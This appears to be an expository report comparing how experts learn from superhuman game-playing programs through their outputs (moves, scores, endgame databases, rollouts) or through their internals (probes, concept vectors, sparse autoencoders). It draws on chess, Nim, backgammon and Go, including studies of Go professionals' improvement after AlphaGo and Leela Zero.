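# Learning from superhuman AI systems: studying their outputs compared with reading their internal representations

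## What it means to learn from a system's outputs or from its internals

Computer programs now do some tasks better than any human expert. Deep Blue, a chess machine, beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of folded proteins better than any person can. People who work on the same tasks might be able to learn from such programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets and look for the part that only the machine has. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

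People can learn from a system by studying its outputs, such as moves, scores or predictions, or by examining its internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Chess players have mostly studied outputs. As Schut and colleagues point out, they ask an engine to evaluate a position or a move. Studying internals takes specialists and access that owners often refuse. DeepMind never released AlphaZero as open source, and *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) lists the community projects, such as Leela Chess Zero, that rebuilt it. The question is whether studying internals has taught people anything they could not have learned from outputs, or could have learned only with much more effort.

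In this report, an output is anything a system returns when someone queries it. Internal representations, or internals, are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, together with its weights. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they determine how the network computes.

### How an AlphaZero-type program works

AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using a policy-value network. This neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move (the policy) and a number estimating the result (the value), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combine the network with a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path through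 a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that the search has seldom visited. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds that estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. After many simulations, the program uses the visit counts to choose a move.

Training begins with random weights and no knowledge beyond the rules. The program plays both sides of a game, and the result, z, then serves to correct the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

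l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the result, p its move probabilities, π the move probabilities that the search arrived at, and θ the weights. The last term keeps the weights small. Since the search usually picks better moves than the network alone, every round gives the network a stronger target. In chess AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours of training, and in a later match of 100 games it won 28 and lost none.

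Silver and colleagues also report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish. Much of AlphaZero's strength therefore comes from how its network evaluates positions. Stockfish at that time used a weighted sum of handwritten features, such as piece values, mobility and king safety. Anyone could read that evaluation term by term, but they would mostly find chess knowledge that humans had put there. Because AlphaZero learned its features instead, they may contain new chess knowledge, but people can't simply read them.

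### Levels of access

People studying a program can have different levels of access to it, which the table lists from least to most.

| What the student gets | Example in chess | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | The move the program plays | Output |
| Scores and displayed lines of search | An evaluation of the position and the continuation the program expects | Output |
| Answers to inputs of the student's own design | The evaluation after removing one pawn from the board | Output |
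| Gradients and attributions | A number for how much each square contributed to the evaluation | Hard case |
| Activations | The values of the 16,384 units in one late layer of AlphaZero, for one position | Internal |
| Weights | Every parameter, with the freedom to run, alter and retrain the network | Internal |

These kinds of access are listed roughly in order of strength. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, notes that anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities behind an answer, but the answer alone does not reveal them. It compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and holding the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Designing one's own inputs fits this order less neatly because it concerns what the student can ask rather than what the system returns. Someone who reads published games sees the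 moves but cannot query the system, whereas someone with an engine on a laptop can change one thing in a position and see how the score changes, a technique called perturbation.

Auditors describe access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they don't use these terms consistently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as designing inputs and seeing outputs, and white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients. Their grey-box category includes both output probabilities and the activations of inner neurons. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a language model before and after further training, also treats the scores at the output layer as grey-box. But in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records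 of tool use, but no internals. For learning from a system, the simplest distinction is to count as output whatever the system returns to an ordinary query. A chess engine's evaluation is therefore output, because the engine shows it to every user.

A search tree belongs with the outputs, even though the program builds it between receiving a position and playing a move. The tree consists of chess moves, visit counts and values, and anyone who could query the network on positions of their choice could rebuild it by running the same search. This is true even if the owner shows only one line of the tree. The activations that the network produces at each position in the tree are internal, and Schut and colleagues used them together with search trees.

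The gradient of an output with respect to the input describes the system's behaviour, though access to the weights makes it easier to compute. It lists how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. A program with the weights can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. A student without them can estimate it by slightly changing one input number at a time and recording the change in the score, which takes d + 1 queries for an input of d numbers. This requires a finely graded score, because a small change in the input often leaves the chosen move the same. In chess, most of the input is binary, recording for example whether a knight is on a square, so a slight change to one of these numbers doesn't correspond to a real position. Removing the knight and querying the system again is often a better experiment. A gradient with respect to a hidden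 layer does require access to the internals, because it refers to quantities that no query returns.

Language models can also output explanations. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, distinguish "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, from "agentic" ones, in which the model teaches a person in conversation and adapts to what that person knows. A model's explanation of its own reasoning is still an output, and it may misdescribe that reasoning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can be a rationalisation after the fact.

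### Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A chess player can't interpret sixteen thousand activations directly, so researchers need tools to turn them into something a person can use. The simplest tool is a probe. The researcher labels several thousand positions for some property, such as whether White's king is in check, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activations. If the model also predicts accurately on new positions, the layer carries that information in an accessible form. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of showing a causal link among the known weaknesses of such methods. Different sets of labelled examples can also give inconsistent results.

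The weights of such a probe define a direction in the space of activations. If the direction represents one concept, it is called a concept vector, and the further a position's activations lie along it, the more strongly the position shows the concept. Concept vectors can also be found without labels. Schut and colleagues paired the continuation that AlphaZero's search selected with one that it scored lower, then looked for a sparse vector whose dot product with the activations is higher along the selected line. Other positions that meet the same conditions serve as prototypes, which are worked examples of a concept that may have no name.

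A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a whole layer's activations z as a long list of features f, and to rebuild z from that list. It is also trained to use only a few features for any one input. A common loss is ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ẑ is the rebuilt version of z and λ sets the penalty for using features. A person then collects the inputs that activate a given feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common.

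A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already labelled, so it can confirm that a network contains a human idea but cannot supply a new one. SAEs and unlabelled concept vectors can find patterns that people have no word for, but someone must then work out what each pattern is. All three methods depend on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it.

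### Answers, rules and reasons

A person can learn an answer, a rule or a reason from a system. An answer settles a single case, such as the best move in one position or the shape of one protein. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives AlphaFold as an example of people gaining little beyond answers. Biologists use its predictions as a tool, but they have not yet become new human intuitions, whereas some of the ideas of AlphaGo and AlphaZero have.

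A student who learns a rule can apply it to cases they have not seen. Chess requires such rules because it has too many possible positions to list an answer for each; *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs for games, puts the number at around 10⁴⁷. Studying examples does not always reveal the rule behind them. In an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people could not reliably infer a relation from training examples, but they could apply a program's symbolic definition of it to new cases. According to that paper, the strongest test of machine teaching is whether scientists can afterwards solve problems they could not solve before, which is close to a criterion the computer scientist Donald Michie set decades earlier.

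The practical value of knowing why a rule holds is easy to underrate. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, model a farmer with a single trial in which to learn the effects of two fertilizers. If he knows that both work mostly by supplying nitrogen, he can design the trial to learn about both at once by applying them in equal parts. Suppose that the noise in the trial is as large as his initial uncertainty about each fertilizer, and that the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. By the paper's formulas, he can then expect to cut his uncertainty, measured as variance, by about 58 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a farmer who takes the effects to be unrelated. The advantage disappears as the number of trials grows without limit, because enough data make any starting idea irrelevant.

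### The output-only control

Davies and Sankar also cite a field experiment in Uganda, in which farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received data alone. Claims about internals need a similar comparison. Suppose researchers extract a concept from a network, teach it to experts through examples, and the experts improve. Good examples from a superhuman player might have helped them anyway, however the researchers picked them. The researchers therefore need an output-only control group, taught with material chosen using outputs alone, to see whether it learns as much for the same effort. Both groups should have the same skill, time and number of examples, at a similar level of difficulty.

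Whoever chooses the control material also has to try to make it instructive. Random positions are a weak control, because a chess coach with an ordinary engine would look for positions where the engine's move surprises strong players or where its evaluation changes after a long search. Schut and colleagues taught their concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and compared the result with teaching from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The weaker version learned more from the selected positions than from the random ones, but this doesn't show how much it would have learned from a coach's selection. They describe no comparison group for the human grandmasters in the same study.

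The comparison between outputs and internals depends largely on the qualifier "for the same effort". Some argue that outputs would be enough in principle, given unlimited queries. Casper and colleagues reply that, in practice, there are so many possible inputs that anyone without access to the internals must guess which ones are relevant. A fair comparison has to count the queries, computing and researchers' hours that each approach requires.

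### A worked example: Nim

In a one-pile version of Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three objects, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose a student can query a program that makes a winning move whenever one exists. From 5 objects it takes 1, from 6 it takes 2, from 7 it takes 3, and from 9 it takes 1 again. A dozen queries are enough to suggest the rule of always leaving a multiple of four. The student can also work out why the rule succeeds. Whatever the opponent takes, the next move can bring the total for the two turns to four, so the pile falls from one multiple of four to the next until it is empty. A student who understands this has nothing more to learn from the program's internals, and can even handle a version that the program never played, by leaving multiples of five when the limit is four objects per turn.

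In the game with several piles, a player takes any number of objects from any one pile. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, there are twelve legal moves, and the only winning one is to take 2 from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. A student might collect the positions that the oracle leaves. With three piles of different sizes up to seven, there are seven such positions: 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6. The largest pile equals the sum of the other two in the first six positions, but not in 3-5-6. The positions 1-3-4, 1-5-6 and 2-3-5 also fit this pattern, yet they lose for the player who leaves them.

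The correct rule, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901, uses binary numbers. Write each pile in binary and add the columns without carrying, so that a column with an even number of ones gives 0 and a column with an odd number gives 1:

| Pile | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Sum without carrying | 010 |

A winning move makes every column of the sum 0. Here the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Reducing the pile of 3 (011) to 1 (001) makes that column 0. Changing the middle digit of the piles of 4 or 5 would enlarge them to 6 or 7, which the rules forbid.

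The rule is hard to guess from moves but easy to see by watching a program compute it. Something like this happened in 1951, when the British firm Ferranti exhibited Nimrod, a machine that played Nim and showed its calculations on panels of lights. The blog post *First Computer Exclusively Designed to Play a Game* (2012) quotes its designer, John Bennett, who recalled that most visitors just admired the lights, but a few studied the algorithm and persisted until they beat the machine. His recollection is only an anecdote and includes no count of visitors who won without studying anything.

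The program contains the rule but not the reason it works, which a reader would still have to work out. Bouton's proof supplies it. From a sum of zero, every move changes at least one column, so the sum is no longer zero. From any other sum, some move restores zero, and the empty table has a sum of zero. A student who sees only the program's outputs can also make progress. She can fix two piles and ask which third pile makes the position lost for the player to move. For piles of 1 and 2 the answer is 3, for 1 and 4 it is 5, for 2 and 4 it is 6, and for two equal piles it is no third pile. Someone who thought of binary numbers could get from there to the rule, and Bouton found it without a machine. In this example, reading the program saves the student a long search and the need for the lucky idea of using binary.

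The saving also depends on what kind of program the system has learned. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style system on Nim and found that it could handle fewer than ten piles, but on larger boards its value estimates were no better than random guesses. The obstacle was parity, because every column of the binary sum depends on whether a count is odd or even. If one pile is hidden, the others give no clue to who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess or Go board still gives some. A network that learns by gradual improvement therefore has little to build on. Anyone who looked for the binary rule inside a system trained on these larger boards would probably find no trace of it.

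## Before AlphaGo: endgame databases, backgammon programs and chess computers

Nimrod, a 1951 machine that played Nim, followed a rule that a patient visitor could learn by watching its lights. Chess endgame databases, which programmers began building around 1970, also play perfectly, but without such a rule. Each database covers one small set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. For every arrangement of those pieces, it lists the result with best play on both sides and, if one side can win, how many moves the win takes.

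### Building a database backwards from checkmate

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method, called retrograde analysis, in 1965. A program first generates every position with the chosen pieces. For king and queen against king, the board's symmetry means the program has to consider only ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or at most 37,200 positions. The program then marks every checkmate and works backwards one move at a time. The table shows one short chain of positions.

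| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Moves by either side until mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | 0 (checkmate) |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | 1 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | 2 |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | 3 |

White needs only one good move, so a position with White to move gets a number as soon as any move from it leads to a numbered position. A position with Black to move gets a number only when every legal move leads to a numbered position. In the third row, Black can go to b8 or d8, and the queen mates next move either way. When another pass adds no new numbers, the positions still without a number are draws. If a capture is possible, the program also needs the finished database for the pieces that would remain.

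A player with the database can win as fast as possible by always choosing the move with the lowest number, but the numbers don't show why that move is best. They also depend on what the programmer chose to count. Some databases count the moves to checkmate, and others count the moves to the next capture, promotion or mate. A database of the second kind may therefore rank capturing a rook above a move that leads to a quicker mate.

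Studying the inside of an endgame database would not teach a player ideas such as driving the king to the edge. The database consists of positions and numbers, and the program that built it contains the rules of chess and a labelling procedure that is the same for every ending. But the database's answers are never wrong, and a player can look up any position it covers. These databases therefore show how much experts can learn from perfect outputs alone.

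### Walter Browne's two games

Players had considered queen against rook a win for the queen since the eighteenth century, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book of analysis on it. Ken Thompson computed the whole ending in the 1970s, and his chess machine Belle used the result to defend with the rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* includes an eyewitness account of a tournament where Thompson and his companions challenged top players to win with the queen. The players said it was easy but repeatedly failed.

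Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played two such games. *(Game-)tree searcher search*, an article in the journal of the computer-games association, dates his demonstration to 1977, while the Chess.com user DavidMMIX dates it to 1978 in *Browne v Belle*. In the first game Browne had a position in which perfect play wins the rook or gives mate within 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 45 moves Browne saw that he would not win in time. He studied the ending, returned later that month to play from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

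DavidMMIX attributes the win to repeated zugzwang in the last 16 moves. A player in zugzwang would be safe if he could pass, but has to move. François-André Danican Philidor published the basic example for this ending in 1777. White has the king on c6 and the queen on a5, and Black has the king on b8 and the rook on b7. If Black is to move, the rook has to leave its king's side, and White wins the rook with a series of checks, the last of which also attacks it. If the rook goes to b2, for instance, the first check, on e5, already does so. If White is to move, the queen goes from a5 to e5, then to a1 and back to a5, giving check on the first two moves. Black's king can only step into the corner and out again, so the same position returns with Black to move.

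Browne clearly improved between the two games. But with only two games, played from different starting positions, we cannot tell how much he learned from the machine's defence and how much he worked out by ordinary analysis.

### John Roycroft and the two bishops

Thompson's 1983 database for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops generally win. Chess writers had thought that the knight could generally draw, largely because of a defensive set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. Capturing the knight can take as many as 66 moves, so the fifty-move rule would turn some of the bishops' wins into draws.

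John Roycroft, a British specialist in endgame studies, tried to master this ending, which a machine had solved completely, and described the attempt in a paper titled "Expert against Oracle". Donald Michie was following the work because he wanted to know whether some subjects are too complicated for people to master even when a machine has all the answers. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. A later test of his play showed that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master all of the ending.

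The result led Michie and Hayes-Michie to an ending they considered even less accessible, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. They took one of the longest wins from the database and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. The researchers thought the problem's complexity had awed the others, though busy grandmasters may have had other reasons not to answer. The task was also harder than studying a database, because a single line of best play does not show what would have happened if the losing side had defended differently, which is often what explains a move.

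### How John Nunn turned a database into advice

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, had much more success. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he used Thompson's databases to analyse more than twenty types of ending. He divided the win with queen against rook into four phases. White first brings up the king and drives Black's king towards an edge of the board. Black can then use the rook as a barrier on the fourth rank from that edge, and later on the third and the second. White breaks each barrier in turn and reaches Philidor's position.

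The third-rank barrier causes the most trouble. Black holds it simply by keeping the rook on that rank, and Nunn thought that even a strong player could not find the winning method during a game without already knowing it. He considered it enough to learn how to win two positions. In the harder one, White wins by moving the queen back to f4 from a square where it seems to dominate the board. This leaves the rook no safe square on the third rank, so Black has to move the king. If the king goes to d7, queen checks on a4, a7 and c5 push Black back to the second rank.

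Nunn could look up in the database that the retreat to f4 wins, but he had to work out the barrier, the phases and the reason for the retreat himself. He could do so because he could test any idea against the database's perfect answers. If White's king seemed to belong on a certain square, he could move it to an adjacent square and see whether the win disappeared or took longer. This is a form of perturbation, and Nunn already had good guesses about what to change.

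Useful advice also requires giving up some of the database's precision. Writers on this ending sometimes recommend a slightly slower win because it is more systematic and intuitive. When Hannes Stefánsson beat Karsten Müller, himself an author on endgames, Nunn found one move that wasted four moves and another that wasted three, but still judged the play precise and logical. Other grandmasters have failed with far better information than Browne had. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich had a won position with the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko. On move 110 he gave a natural-looking check that was not part of the winning plan, and on the next move he put his king on a square that let Jakovenko force stalemate.

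The longest defence is not always the hardest for a person to beat. In an experiment with this ending, a database program that used an analysis of human play caused larger errors on average than a standard database program. The number of moves to mate measures difficulty for a perfect player, so someone choosing teaching examples has to judge difficulty for people separately.

### Michie's three criteria

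Nunn turned positions into rules himself, but Michie wanted machines to do it. Michie and Hayes-Michie note that experts are often confident they can state the rules they use, but are usually wrong. The more complex the skill, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert, so a master teaches an apprentice mainly through a carefully ordered series of examples. Their programs also tried to learn from examples. Ross Quinlan's ID3 takes positive and negative cases described by a fixed list of attributes and builds a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a verdict. People can read the tree, and the researchers found that such rules greatly helped users understand their own subject.

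A person has to choose the attributes for ID3, though. For queen against rook, someone who already understood the ending could suggest attributes such as "the rook is on the third rank", but for two bishops against a queen nobody knew what to suggest. Stephen Muggleton's programs DUCE and CIGOL addressed this problem by inventing intermediate concepts from the data. The project's final aim was to teach these concepts to human experts.

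In a 1988 paper on the future of machine learning, Michie set out three criteria:

- **Weak:** the program uses sample data to improve its performance on later data.
- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in explicit symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** people can also use that statement to perform better themselves, without the computer's help.

Muggleton and colleagues later made the last criterion more precise by requiring that a person taught by the machine do better than someone who has studied the training data alone. The revised criterion therefore includes the output-only control needed to support a claim about learning from internals, and researchers have since applied it in controlled experiments. An endgame database does not meet even the weak criterion, because it computes its answers instead of learning from data. Nunn's readers received the kind of teaching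 that the ultra-strong criterion requires, but Nunn provided it, not the database.

### TD-Gammon and the opening roll

By the early 1990s, experts were learning from the outputs of a program that had itself learned to play. Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network, by having it play backgammon against itself. In backgammon, two players each race fifteen checkers around a track of 24 points, moving according to the dice. If a checker is alone on a point, the opponent can land there and send it back to the start. A win normally scores one point, or two if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board, which is called a gammon.

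The network takes a position and estimates the probabilities of the possible results. After each move, training adjusts its weights w by

Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₖ lists how strongly each weight affects the estimate at step k. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions. Each estimate thus moves towards the one that follows it, and at the end of the game the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁. A version trained on about 1.5 million games lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon was therefore about as good as the best players overall, rather than clearly superhuman. Kit Woolsey, another leading expert, thought its judgement of unclear positions was far better than his own, although he could still beat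 it in some technical situations.

TD-Gammon's best-known lesson is how to play an opening roll of 4-1. Each player numbers the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction of travel. Experts traditionally moved one checker from 13 to 9 and another from 6 to 5. The second move, called slotting, leaves a lone checker on the 5 point in the hope of adding another next turn to make a strong block. TD-Gammon rated the moves from 13 to 9 and from 24 to 23 higher, though the latter separates the two checkers furthest from home. Tesauro reported in 1995 that experts had almost universally switched to this play.

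After a player slots, the opponent can hit the checker on the 5 point with 15 of the 36 possible rolls (any roll containing a four, along with 3-1, 2-2 and 1-1). A checker hit there loses 20 steps of progress, while one hit on the 23 point loses only two. But if the checker on the 5 point is not hit, the player has a good chance of making a very valuable point. Experts could calculate all this before TD-Gammon, but they could not tell whether the potential gain outweighed the risk.

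A rollout can settle such a question. The program plays the game to the end thousands of times from each of the two positions, with different dice, and averages the results. For the 4-1 roll, the two plays differed by only a few hundredths of a point per game. If the true difference is 0.04 and a quarter of games end in a gammon, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and it takes nearly 9,000 games with each play for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Since 4-1 is one of fifteen equally likely opening rolls, a player would have to play about 260,000 games to try each play that often.

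A rollout's accuracy depends on how well the program plays, and Tesauro acknowledged that the network's estimates could be wrong by around a tenth of a point, which is more than the difference between many plays. He said the errors for two similar positions tend to be similar, so they largely cancel when a player compares them. Tesauro was describing his own program's influence, but the change has lasted. Later, stronger programs also rate moving a checker from 24 to 23 as the better play with a 4-1. With a 2-1, however, they rate slotting about equal to separating the back checkers, so experts who had concluded that slotting was always wrong would have overgeneralized.

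Tesauro also looked inside an early version of the network. In a 1992 paper, he plotted the weights from the board to two of its hidden units, which lie between input and output. One unit seemed to respond to who was ahead in the race, and the other to the chances of an attack. Backgammon players already used both ideas. The new advice about openings came from scores and rollouts, and Robertie based his 1993 book *Learning from the Machine* on the program's play.

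### Training against chess computers

A machine can also improve people's play by letting them practise more, without giving them any new rule. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka examined this possibility in a 2023 study of home chess computers, which spread from the late 1970s. Players who bought one might have improved anyway because they were more ambitious, so the study used the fact that chess computers reached different players at different times. If players with early access improved more than others when the machines arrived, and the others caught up once they had access too, ambition alone is a poor explanation. The comparison still works only if the two groups had been improving at similar rates before and nothing else that helps chess players arrived at the same time.

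Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess computers helped players improve by replacing human training partners where these were scarce. Players in cities with strong clubs could already find good opponents, so a computer helped them less. The computers were an imperfect substitute because they did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them had less opportunity to learn how to exploit those mistakes.

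Most of these machines were much weaker than the best human players, especially in the early years. The study is therefore evidence that playing against a program can improve people's chess, but it does not show that they learned anything no human knew. It also measures game results, which do not reveal whether a player learned a new principle or calculated more accurately after extra practice.

### Which outputs became rules

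Experts found rules most easily where they already had words for the alternatives. Backgammon players had long discussed slotting, so a small difference in score was enough to change their advice. Nunn could describe queen against rook in familiar terms such as ranks, barriers and zugzwang, even though some of the moves were surprising. The grandmasters had no agreed way to divide up the play of two bishops against a queen, and seeing a perfectly played example did not give them one.

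The length of the solution also matters. The win with queen against rook takes at most 31 moves, and Nunn could break it into phases with recognisable goals. In 2018, Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo generated the complete seven-piece database, which covers about 424 trillion positions. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and nobody can play them without looking up the moves in the database.

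## Go and chess since 2016: what experts gained from the machines' moves and scores

Chess endgame databases gave experts perfect answers, but only for positions with a handful of pieces. In 2016 Go professionals began to see moves from a program that played the full game better than they did. At first they had little more than the moves. From 2017 they also had programs that scored any position and showed how play might continue, so researchers can compare what experts learn from each kind of output.

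In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

### Move 37 and AlphaGo's published games

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line from the edge, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo had to play on the fifth. Pressing from there lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side, which professionals had learned was too much to give away. AlphaGo's search selected the move even though, as DeepMind later reported, its policy network, first trained on human games, put the chance of a person choosing it at about one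 in ten thousand.

Anyone who replayed the game could see the move and that AlphaGo won, but not how much better the move was than an ordinary one, what reply AlphaGo predicted, or whether the move would still have worked if one stone had been somewhere else. From a single surprising move, players can learn that pressing from the fifth line can be good, but not which positions it suits.

Some players who faced AlphaGo thought it had changed them. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that Lee said he realised he had to study Go more. It adds that Fan Hui, the European champion, saw the game "completely differently" after losing five private games to the program, and that his world ranking rose sharply. But Fan went on to advise DeepMind, so he had seen much more of AlphaGo than people who only read its games.

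Players could learn more when AlphaGo repeated an idea. Around the start of 2017, a newer version played leading professionals online and won all 60 games, Fortune (2017) reported. In some of these games it invaded corners much earlier than people did. When one player has a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from both edges, the other can enter beneath it on the 3-3 point. The invader gets a small corner territory, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals thought the wall was worth more early in the game, so they usually waited. AlphaGo invaded during the opening and left out the last exchange of the traditional sequence, which would have helped the defender repair weak points in the wall. Professionals could work out this reason themselves because they already knew how to judge a wall with weaknesses, and many soon adopted the early invasion.

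### Programs that score any position

DeepMind never released AlphaGo. In February 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his program Leela to use similar methods, and in October he released Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play. David Wu's KataGo followed in 2019. These programs, with the study tools built around them, show several candidate moves for any position, each with a win rate and a likely continuation. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points. Players who disagree with a suggestion can try their own move and see the program's reply.

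Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested whether professionals improved after AlphaGo's games or only after these tools arrived. They collected about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose its own move in every position. Their measure, the Human–AI Gap, is

Δ = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move)

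where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would leave a player with a 54 per cent chance and the player's own move leaves 51 per cent, the gap is three points. Over all the moves it averaged 3.5 points.

The gap hardly changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee. It narrowed clearly once Leela Zero was available, but only in about the first fifty moves of a game. It narrowed gradually, which makes sense because Leela Zero started from random weights and needed months of training to become strong.

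Shin, Kim and Kim used players who had done military service as a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army could enter a tournament once a month at most and had little chance to study with the programs. After October 2017 the gap narrowed by 0.28 points more for players with access than for those who had been in the army. Army service alone did not explain this, since players who served in 2015 had shown no significant decline. But soldiers had less new knowledge to miss before AlphaGo. A soldier in 2018 was cut off from both the programs and colleagues who had learned from them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

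The evidence that AlphaGo's games taught players little is weaker than the evidence for the later gain. Between the Lee match and October 2017, players with access improved by 0.08 points more than soldiers, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true effect could be as large as 0.3 points. The flat trend among all the other players is better evidence. But players may have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, and the 60 online games appeared only ten months before Leela Zero.

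Shin, Kim and Kim say the new tools let players observe the program's reasoning process instead of just its actions. But win rates and lines of play are still outputs, so the study is evidence that experts learn more from detailed outputs they can query than from a fixed set of games. The tools also gave players far more material, chosen to suit them. Professionals could enter a game they had just lost and find the losing move, which they could not do with AlphaGo's games against other people.

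### How much did professional play improve?

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined a wider group of players in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, 749,190 moves in all. For each player in each game, they averaged the difference in win rate between the player's moves and the program's best moves.

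Their study compares games before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela what they treat as the first public program stronger than the best humans. Pascutto wanted to understand deep learning and was not responding to demand from players, so the timing did not depend on how professionals were playing. Tournament rules forbid consulting a program during a game, so any improvement had to come from what players remembered or understood.

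Before the update, the average move lowered a player's win rate by about 2.5 points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. The number of large errors fell by 34 per cent, and the worst mistake in each game shrank by 22 per cent. In the trend model, the gain was about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update and reached 1.3 points by the end of 2019. AlphaGo's online games had appeared just before the update, so we cannot tell from the date alone which of them helped. The slow growth fits better with players studying steadily with the tools.

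Choi and colleagues had no record of who used a program or how often. They therefore compared groups that probably differed in use:

- **Age:** Players younger than about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2017.
- **Country:** Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower.
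- **Skill:** Players in the top tenth of the rankings cut their losses by up to 45 per cent, and those in the bottom fifth by up to 49 per cent.

The older and Japanese players also had access to the programs, so these comparisons probably understate the effect. To check whether any practice partner would help, Choi and colleagues also looked at the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a previous-generation Go program far weaker than professionals, and found no improvement. The Go professionals seem to have improved by learning things from the new programs that they hadn't known, whereas home chess computers had helped players mostly by giving them more practice.

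Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), looked at a much longer period. They took more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, limited to the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns, about 58 billion altogether, to estimate two win rates. One was for the move the professional played and the other for the move KataGo would have chosen. The Decision Quality Index is

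DQI = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

with win rates in per cent, so a move as good as KataGo's scores 100. After allowing for differences between players, decision quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years. It began to climb in 2016 and 2017. The study treats these two years as a single turning point, so it cannot separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the later programs.

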